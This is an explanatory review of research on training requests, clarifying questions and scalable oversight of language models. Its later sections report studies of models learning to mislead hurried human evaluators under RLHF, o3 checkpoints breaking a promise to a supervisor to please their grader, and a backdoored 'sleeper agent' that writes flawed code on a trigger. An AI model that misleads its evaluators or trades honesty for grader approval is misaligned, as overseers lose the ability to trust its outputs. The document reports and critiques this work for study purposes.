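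Preference datasets can also favour complete requests. Djuhera and colleagues audited five public ones: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, two mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs. They had a language model rate how clear and specific each request was. It rated more than 75% of the requests as good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where 35% were average or worse. They attribute the lower ratings to missing context or unclear intentions. HelpSteer2 draws mainly on chat users, so some of the requests rated poorly may be typical of how people write when they need help.

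The language model also sorted requests by task, and put about half of those in HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback under "information seeking". This label is based on what a request asks for, so it can apply even when the writer already knew the answer.

The audit then used a separate reward model to check whether the preferred response in each pair was better. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, its ranking differed from the recorded preference for 20% to 30% of the pairs. Reward models also make mistakes, so these preferences are doubtful but not confirmed to be wrong. The recorded preferences were more reliable in Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers create the worse response by inserting bugs into working code. They know which version is correct before anyone judges it, which shows why answer-aware data appeals to developers.

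Djuhera and colleagues explain why vague requests can be less useful for preference training. Under the usual mathematical model, if people prefer one response with probability p, the difference between the two responses' rewards is

log(p / (1 − p))

If 90% of people prefer the same response, the difference is about 2.2. If a request doesn't specify how long the response should be, people may split evenly between a short one and a long one. The difference is then 0, and the assistant learns almost nothing from the pair about which to prefer. But this depends on the responses being compared. If one response asked how much detail the user wanted and the other guessed badly, most people might prefer the question, and the vague request would provide a strong signal.

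When Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset from the five, they first kept only requests rated good or excellent. They later added some 3,000 requests rated average whose responses had scored well, and performance improved slightly. The additions also raised the share of information-seeking and reasoning tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to less polished requests.

Even in open datasets, it can be hard to tell where a request came from. TuluDPO combines 272,898 preference pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, but does not record which source each example came from. A researcher who wanted to compare its sincere requests with those whose writers already knew the answer would first have to match the examples to the original datasets.

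Outsiders cannot tell what share of a current commercial assistant's training requests came from writers who already knew the answer, because the leading AI companies do not publish the full mix of data that trains their assistants. Djuhera and colleagues note that most keep their preference pairs private. Companies with popular chatbots can draw on many more real requests than the makers of open datasets can, and InstructGPT's developers switched largely to customers' requests once they had them. But training with program-checked rewards requires problems with known solutions.

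## Effects on training for helpfulness

An assistant trained mostly on complete requests gets little practice at noticing when something is missing. The argument that this makes assistants less helpful runs as follows:

1. Training requests contain more of what a good response needs than real requests do.
2. Models learn from training requests when to answer straight away.
3. Real users send more underspecified requests, which leave out facts or preferences needed to settle what the right response is.
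4. Assistants therefore answer real users too soon and guess at whatever is missing.

Guessing is sometimes appropriate, however. Someone who wants the weather in Paris would be annoyed if an assistant asked whether they meant Paris, Texas. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of when an assistant should ask for clarification.

### When asking is better than answering

One ambiguous question that Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, discuss is when the television series *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018. The answer depends on whether the user means the United States or Britain. Suppose that the likelier meaning has probability p. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and dealing with a question costs c. Answering for the likelier meaning is then worth p on average. Asking first is worth 1 − c, as long as the user's reply settles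 the matter. The assistant should ask when

1 − c > p

If c is 0.2, asking is worth 0.8 regardless of p, while answering at once is worth p. The assistant should therefore ask whenever p is below 0.8, for example at 0.6, and answer at once when p is higher, for example at 0.95.

The user may not know the answer to the assistant's question, as when a patient can't remember how quickly a headache began. If the reply settles the matter with probability q, and the assistant otherwise has to guess, asking is better only when q × (1 − p) > c, where p is the probability that a guess is right and c is the value lost by asking. With p at 0.6 and c at 0.2, q has to exceed 0.5. A wrong answer may also do harm, as premature medical advice can. If a wrong answer is worth −5 instead of 0, answering at once is worth only 0.7 even when p is 0.95, so the assistant should ask.

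A wrong guess may be easy for the user to correct. If having to correct it lowers the answer's value from 1 to 0.7, and the guess is right with probability p = 0.6, answering at once has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is better than asking. Much of the disagreement about whether assistants guess too often is about the size of this drop in value.

The calculation also shows why the mix of training requests matters. If 10% of them have a p of 0.6 and the rest have a p of 0.95, a model earns 0.915 on average by always answering and 0.935 by asking only when it should. If half the requests have a p of 0.6, the averages are 0.775 and 0.875. Learning when to ask raises the average five times as much with the second mix, so training would push the model toward it much harder.

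### How complete the requests are

The makers of OpenAssistant and HSS-Synth, among others, discouraged or filtered out unclear and incomplete requests. Requests from chatbot users are often less complete. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,580 queries from five widely used benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries in more than one class. The 18% is probably the most relevant figure, since a person who makes an open-ended request, such as for a poem, may be happy to leave the details to the assistant. Not all of these benchmarks took their queries from real users.

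Nobody seems to have measured the completeness of training requests and real requests on the same scale. Some training datasets, such as HelpSteer2, draw on chat logs and contain vague requests too. The claim that training requests are more complete than real ones is well supported for some datasets, such as those made by instruction backtranslation, but it is a guess for commercial assistants, whose developers have many real requests to train on.

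A missing detail also matters less if the model can supply it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models correctly inferred 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Writing out every requirement did not consistently help either, because models have trouble following many requirements at once and some requirements conflict. An assistant that asked about every gap might therefore do no better than one that asked about a few important ones.

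### How models learn to answer at once

A model can learn to answer too soon even when it is trained on incomplete requests, because of how developers usually judge its responses. In standard preference training, the conversation ends with the response being judged, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied. If the judge gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a question scores 0, and a guess with probability p of being correct scores p on average. The guess scores higher whenever p is above 0, including at 0.6, where asking would have served the user better.

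Human judges could give a clarifying question credit by imagining the conversation that would follow. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that judges find this difficult and prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant.

In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One response supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of correctness gave both responses 0, because the code was wrong and the question included no code. The question scored well above the code only when the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored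 the outcome.

Judges of underspecified requests also have to supply the missing context themselves. Malaviya and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting judgements from people and language models on 1,881 queries, comparing three pairs of models. For some judgements, they added context as follow-up questions and answers. When the query asked for help with pumpkin pie, for example, these covered dietary restrictions and the number of servings. With context, agreement between judges rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases a different model won. In their explanations, judges also focused less on style and more on whether a response was correct and relevant.

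When Malaviya and colleagues gave the context only to the judges, they found that the models' default responses tended to suit Western, high-income users who were young or middle-aged and had a basic understanding of the topic. The contexts came from language models rather than real users, but they are plausible, since human checkers considered 76% of the follow-up questions important. If judges reward guesses that match their own assumptions, a reward model may learn to apply those assumptions to every user.

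Su and Cardie's results fit the idea that models can see when a clarifying question is needed but learn not to ask it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions in which annotators marked ambiguous questions and listed the possible meanings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to respond, even the models that asked the most clarifying questions did so for only about 5%. However, many models also labelled a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity. Su and Cardie attribute the reluctance to ask to training rewards, but they did not test this, and they used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

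If models guess instead of asking questions because of how they are rewarded, replacing writers who already know the answer with people who are looking for one would not be enough. Their requests would leave out more information, but a judge who saw only one response would still favour a guess. Changing only the judging would not be enough either, because a judge who followed the whole conversation would have little reason to reward questions if every request were already complete. To learn to ask, a model needs both incomplete requests and judgements of how the conversation turns out.

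### What happens when information arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much models' performance drops when users give an instruction over several messages. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into parts, checking and editing splits proposed by a language model. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three.

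A user simulator, a language model playing the user, had all the parts and revealed at most one per message. The assistant did not know that more information was coming. The conversation ended only when the assistant answered correctly or the simulator ran out of parts. As a control, the researchers also listed all the parts in a single message. The results for GPT-4.1, one of 15 models, show the pattern.

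| Task | Complete instruction | All parts in one message | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a data table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the complete instructions. Models given all the parts in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop. Over ten runs of each test, the models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points, which means the models had mainly become less reliable. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two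 parts was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models proposing a full solution too early, making assumptions to do so, and then relying on their own mistaken attempts. A further experiment supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. When the user repeated every part in a final message, it scored 76.6. The model had all the information it needed by then, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

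Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that early guesses are simply errors. They argue that training for helpfulness makes a provisional answer a rational choice, that users expect one, and that the simulated users were unusually passive in not correcting wrong assumptions. A real person who read "three hours" might well reply that some of the snowballs melt. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to assuming that a wrong guess is easy to correct. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that the model may not recover from its first attempt even after the user supplies the missing fact. Laban and colleagues also think their test understates the problem, since its simulated users always end up providing all the necessary information.

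The test only partly represents real use. Its instructions came from benchmarks such as Spider, whose writers could see the database. Splitting an instruction delays the information, but the writer still chose what to include, and the simulator always has the next relevant fact ready. A person with a headache may not know which fact is relevant. The 39% therefore measures how badly models handle late information, which is only part of helping someone who doesn't know what to mention. It also can't show that the requests in training data are the cause, because the test did not vary that data.

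### Newer models

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The loss shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 627 split instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a developer who tested only on complete requests could pick the wrong model for users who reveal their needs gradually.

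The researchers then replayed the conversations with each of the assistant's earlier responses replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Removing the early answers helped in some tasks and hurt in others, and the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores for calling software tools rose by 0.223, but scores for writing code fell by 0.133, presumably because an early draft is often worth building on. In tasks where answers were simply right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

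Some users also change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations included more requirements that the user later dropped or replaced. Clearly stating the user's final wishes at the end recovered only part of the loss relative to a single complete request.

Current assistants differ in how readily they ask for clarification, and the evidence does not show that they all share a bias toward answering. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions from which the person or thing being asked about had been removed. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, and answered anyway in the rest. The rate in Su and Cardie's test was only 5%, but the questions there had two possible meanings, which is a much less obvious defect than a missing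 subject. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing details, a language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked something. The Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of the trials in which they asked something.

### Training models to ask

Researchers have changed this behaviour by judging responses on what happens later in the conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi did so with questions from Natural Questions and AmbigQA for which different annotators had given different answers:

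1. The model produces several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. A simulated user stands in for each annotator and replies to each question according to the answer that annotator wanted.
3. The model gives a final answer to each simulated user.
4. The preferred response is the one that gives the most users the answer they wanted. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

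The table compares models on F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the final answers match those the annotators wanted. Every model outside the first row always asks a question. The models in the third row were trained on an existing reward model's preferences between clarifying questions. The reward model's input did not include what came after each question.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
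|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitate examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learn from single-response preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then learn from the outcome of the conversation | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging by outcomes raised scores 5 to 7 points above imitation alone, while judging single responses changed them by −0.6 to 2.4 points. This is good evidence that the method of judging matters. Some of the advantage may be artificial, though, because the simulated user already had the answer to its own question. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain hints. That might explain why asking for clarification also helped with unambiguous questions, on which Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3.

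Learning when to ask clarifying questions proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56% of the questions and scored only 24.3. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible response, a user simulator with a goal in mind continues the conversation for a few turns, and a program works out

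value of a response = average over simulated continuations of [ task success + quality of the interaction − penalty for length ]

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. They report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but from a low starting point. On maths problems, for instance, the best version raised accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%.

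In a study of CollabLLM, 201 paid participants each wrote a document with help from CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants took longest with the instructed model, and one complained that it repeated the same questions "over and over". Participants chose from a list of topics and had only a rough idea of what they wanted. This is closer to real use than a simulation, but none of them had needed the document before the study.

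On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked about 52.84% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.26% for the original model and 15.44% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.32% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90.40% for the original model. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than the original only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous:

(90.40 − 72.32) / [ (90.40 − 72.32) + (52.84 − 16.26) ] ≈ 0.33

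Annotators considered 56% of the questions in AmbigQA ambiguous, while Malaviya and colleagues classed 18% of benchmark queries as incomplete. Training an assistant to ask clarifying questions would be worthwhile at the higher rate but harmful at the lower one. A developer therefore can't decide how often an assistant should ask without knowing how often its users send unclear queries.

More recent methods are better at distinguishing requests that need clarification from those that don't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only instructed to clarify either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards asking only when the request is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model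 that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model for software tasks matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In that study, additional questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

Much of this training still depends on somebody knowing the answer in advance. The request no longer reveals everything, but the simulated user has a definite goal, and scoring often requires a correct answer. A model trained this way learns to draw out information the user has, but may learn much less about helping someone who hasn't yet worked out what they want.

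### Evidence that clearer instructions help

The best evidence against the argument comes from *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026), in which more polished training requests produced better models. The model being trained wrote two responses to each of 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback. If the worse response scored below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the instruction on seven qualities, including clarity, specificity and completeness, and rewrote it. GPT-4o rewrote about 30% of the instructions. The researchers repeated the process up to three times, then trained models on preferences between responses to the final instructions.

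| Model and benchmark | Original instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench win rate | 39.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench win rate | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 13.0% | 14.6% |

These figures are for direct preference optimization. A second training method also did better with refined instructions, although a few results on other measures were slightly worse. Lee and colleagues argue that a vague instruction produces few good responses and many useless ones, so the model has little to learn from comparing them. A developer who replaced complete requests with vague ones, and changed nothing else, might well get a worse assistant.

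The study does not show that filling in missing details caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues checked which changes to an instruction correlated with better-scoring responses. All the correlations were weak, with slightly negative ones for completeness and specificity and slightly positive ones for clarity, safety and conciseness. Simply discarding weak instructions made the results worse, with Llama 3's AlpacaEval figure falling from 11.9% to 9.0%. The smaller dataset may explain that, but the weak instructions may also have contained something useful.

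The benchmarks also could not have detected the predicted harm. The study's three benchmarks, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Evol-Instruct, all use fixed requests, and a language model judges the responses. MT-Bench's second turn is the same whatever the assistant says in the first. If an assistant asked a clarifying question, nobody would answer it, and the judge would compare the question with a full response from another model. An assistant that had learned to guess could therefore score higher on all three. Lee and colleagues also trained a model on medical preferences and tested it with medical exam questions, which also leave nothing to clarify.

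Comparisons of real and written prompts have the same weakness. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) built a training set mainly from 246,750 WildChat conversations with new responses from a Qwen model. On average over nine benchmarks, it produced a better model than Tulu 3's fine-tuning data, a leading open mixture about two and a half times as large. But the two datasets also differed in which models wrote the responses, and this has a large effect. When Feuer and Hegde kept the source of prompts the same and varied only the response model, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0. Nguyen and colleagues held the response model fixed when they compared users' instructions with generated ones, but they too relied on AlpacaEval.

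Researchers could run a more direct test fairly cheaply. They could train one model on the original UltraFeedback instructions and another on the refined ones, give both the split instructions from Laban and colleagues' test, and record how often each model asked questions, how often it guessed, and whether it eventually solved the task. If the model trained on refined instructions did as well or better, that would be strong evidence against the argument. If it scored higher on AlpacaEval but guessed more and recovered less often, developers would have reason to distrust the benchmark gains. Adding a second pair of models, trained on the outcomes of conversations instead of single responses, would show whether the requests or the judging matters more.

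## Effects on human oversight

A judge has to know enough to tell a good response from a bad one, but the people an assistant serves often don't. Suppose one response to the headache message sends the person to an emergency room, while another recommends painkillers and a dark room. A doctor who knows the cause is a brain haemorrhage will choose the first. Someone without a diagnosis might choose the second because it is calm and well explained. The doctor's labels are reliable, but the doctor may not notice that a frightened patient wouldn't understand the better response. The patient would notice this, but may also prefer whichever response sounds more convincing.

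A simple formula shows what each kind of judge encourages:

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that half of the responses are correct, and that a judge who knows the answer approves 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. Raising the share of correct responses by 10 percentage points then raises the overall approval rate by 8 points. If the judge can barely tell right from wrong, and approves 70% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy raises the approval rate by only 2 points. Making wrong responses more convincing, so that this judge approves 60% of them, raises it by 5 points. Training with the second judge therefore rewards persuasion more than accuracy, if both are equally easy to improve.

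Developers can collect requests from people who want answers and have better-informed people judge the responses. This works for questions such as how to remove a wine stain, but not when finding the answer would take too long or when nobody knows it. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks like these, which people cannot easily check.

### When judges cannot check the answer

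In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two small models, one for multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens (the QuALITY dataset) and one for programming problems (the APPS dataset).

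On QuALITY, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers took the right answers for QuALITY from readers who had no time limit. For APPS, they used an average of 34 tests per problem to determine whether a program was correct.

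| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, the two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

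Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The programming reward was modeled on how people check a program when they don't know whether it works. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

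How much of this would happen in ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the story. The model in training received a version cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When they tried to reproduce the original setup, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. After they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

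Wen and colleagues withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text, as they explain in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. This fairly represents an uninformed judge. But the model in training usually couldn't find the answer either, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better, whereas oversight researchers mostly worry about models that know more than their judges. The experiment is good evidence that hurried people accept well-argued errors, but it probably overstates how often ordinary training produces them.

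### Learning what the grader wants

Later research asked whether models learn to follow their grader's wishes in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and one that wants to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to separate the two:

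1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They used documents because a model that read about the grader's wishes in its prompt might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

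A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and sided with the grader anyway. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, in 14 coding tests where the grader wanted a different coding style from the users or developers, though its strength varied by test. None of these versions had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

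The experiment did not vary whether the grader knew the right answer, but it implies that a model that tries to please its grader will aim for what looks correct if the grader can be fooled. The same model will try to be correct if the grader checks responses against a correct answer, so a developer can't tell from high scores on problems with known solutions whether the model is trying to be correct or to please the grader.

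### Questions with hidden answers

Researchers usually test an oversight method on questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. One such design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of experts. The non-experts try to answer correctly with the model's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts' answers.

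In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked participants to answer exam questions and time-limited QuALITY questions by discussing each one with a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants did better than the chatbot alone or people without help, but worse than experts.

Other researchers used QuALITY to test debate, in which two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers before a judge who sees only their arguments and short quotations from the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et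 al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was designed partly for sandwiching experiments. Other experts in the question writer's field answered 65% correctly (Rein et al., 2023). Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, while guessing would yield 25%. Leading models have since passed the experts' score, so their ability on these questions no longer falls between that of non-experts and experts.

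In each of these datasets, someone who knew the answer prepared the question. QuALITY's writers had read the whole story, and GPQA's writers were experts who also supplied the correct option. Like real users, the judges don't know the answer, but the questions they work on were designed as tests.

### From hidden answers to unknown ones

Researchers hope that a method that helps judges find a hidden answer will also help when nobody knows the answer. This depends on the two situations being alike in several ways.

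The questions in these datasets are better formed than those in open research. GPQA's writers revised their questions after feedback from other experts, which removed some ambiguities. People working on an open problem may not yet know which question to ask, and the one they ask may rest on a false presupposition. In the QuALITY debates, each debater had to defend one of the answers, and neither could win by showing that the question made no sense. Even with careful preparation, experts agreed with GPQA's answers only 74% of the time, after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised.

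**One of the options is right.** When there are two options and exactly one is correct, finding a flaw in one argument settles the question. If a judge spots the flaw in the wrong argument with probability d and otherwise guesses, accuracy is

d + (1 − d) / 2

A judge with d at 0.76 would reach 88% accuracy, the same as the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study. Suppose that in 30% of real cases both proposed answers are wrong. A judge who has to choose one can't be right in those cases, so accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.88, or about 62%. Judges who could reject both answers might do better, but a test in which one answer is always right can't measure that.

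In debate experiments on datasets with an answer key, researchers use the key to assign one debater the correct answer. Nobody can do this on an open problem, where both debaters may sincerely defend the same kind of mistake. Judges of QuALITY debates can also rely on quotations from a text that settles the question, but no such text exists for a dispute about how a future AI system will behave. A dataset with an answer key contains only questions that people have managed to answer, so it can't include errors that no expert would recognise.

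Debate might still work on open problems despite these differences. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is some reason to expect debate to keep working as models improve, but mainly where one side is defending the true answer and has evidence to quote.

Defenders of these experiments can make a strong argument that an oversight method can't be scored without a known key. Without one, Wen and colleagues would have seen approval rise and concluded that their models had improved. But researchers can keep the key and still make the questions less artificial. They could include questions with a false premise, or debates in which both answers are wrong, and let the judge say so. They could also use questions that nobody can answer yet but that an experiment or future event will settle. Researchers would then have the key when they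 score the answers, but nobody could have used it to write the questions.

### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can use software to check whether results on prepared problems carry over to natural ones, because they can study both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. This gave the researchers training examples and, for testing, an answer key showing what a good critique should mention.

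"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested its critic on ChatGPT's own mistakes. On code with these natural errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Training on planted bugs therefore taught the model something useful about natural ones, which is evidence that prepared problems can be useful for oversight.

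The evidence for natural bugs is less complete. Researchers know when a critic has missed a planted bug, but they can test it only on natural bugs that someone has noticed, so the test leaves out the bugs that fool everyone. The critic also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and these are hard for a rater to recognise without knowing the code well. Contractors working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

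A high score on planted errors is also poor evidence that a detector will catch other errors. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity to tell whether its output is faulty. Earlier researchers had developed the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. The detector scored 99.3% on that model, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. The sleeper agent had learned to write bad code on cue, while the other model was failing at hard problems, so the detector may have had nothing similar to find.

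### Expert labels without an answer key

Some judgements have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It scored the models by how well their choices matched experienced researchers' preferences, since nobody knew which research would turn out to be more valuable.

Even in Baig and colleagues' study, many of the requests started from an answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 each of 93 human-written proposals and had it infer a question that might have motivated the proposal, much as in instruction backtranslation. They discarded questions that were vague or gave away the proposal's main idea, and added some of their own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in response to the final 45 questions.

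Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the discussion.

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
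| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs | 77% |

The researchers agreed about as often as if they had been guessing, except when they were very confident and had discussed the proposals. These cases were only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The final benchmark also requires a researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, according to the announcement of *TASTE*.

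This filtering makes the benchmark more reliable but less representative of the decisions research managers face, many of which presumably involve proposals that experts disagree or are unsure about. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Only 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. Future experiments could settle some of the disagreements about expectations, but not how much novelty should count relative to importance.

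The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other leading models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within that range. A low score could mean that a model judges research poorly or that it has consistent views that differ from those of ten researchers. The labels cannot show whose views are better.

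The comparison with people is also uneven. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could revise their labels after talking to each other, while the models judged alone. Another calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The creator argued that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion, and Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more thinking time.

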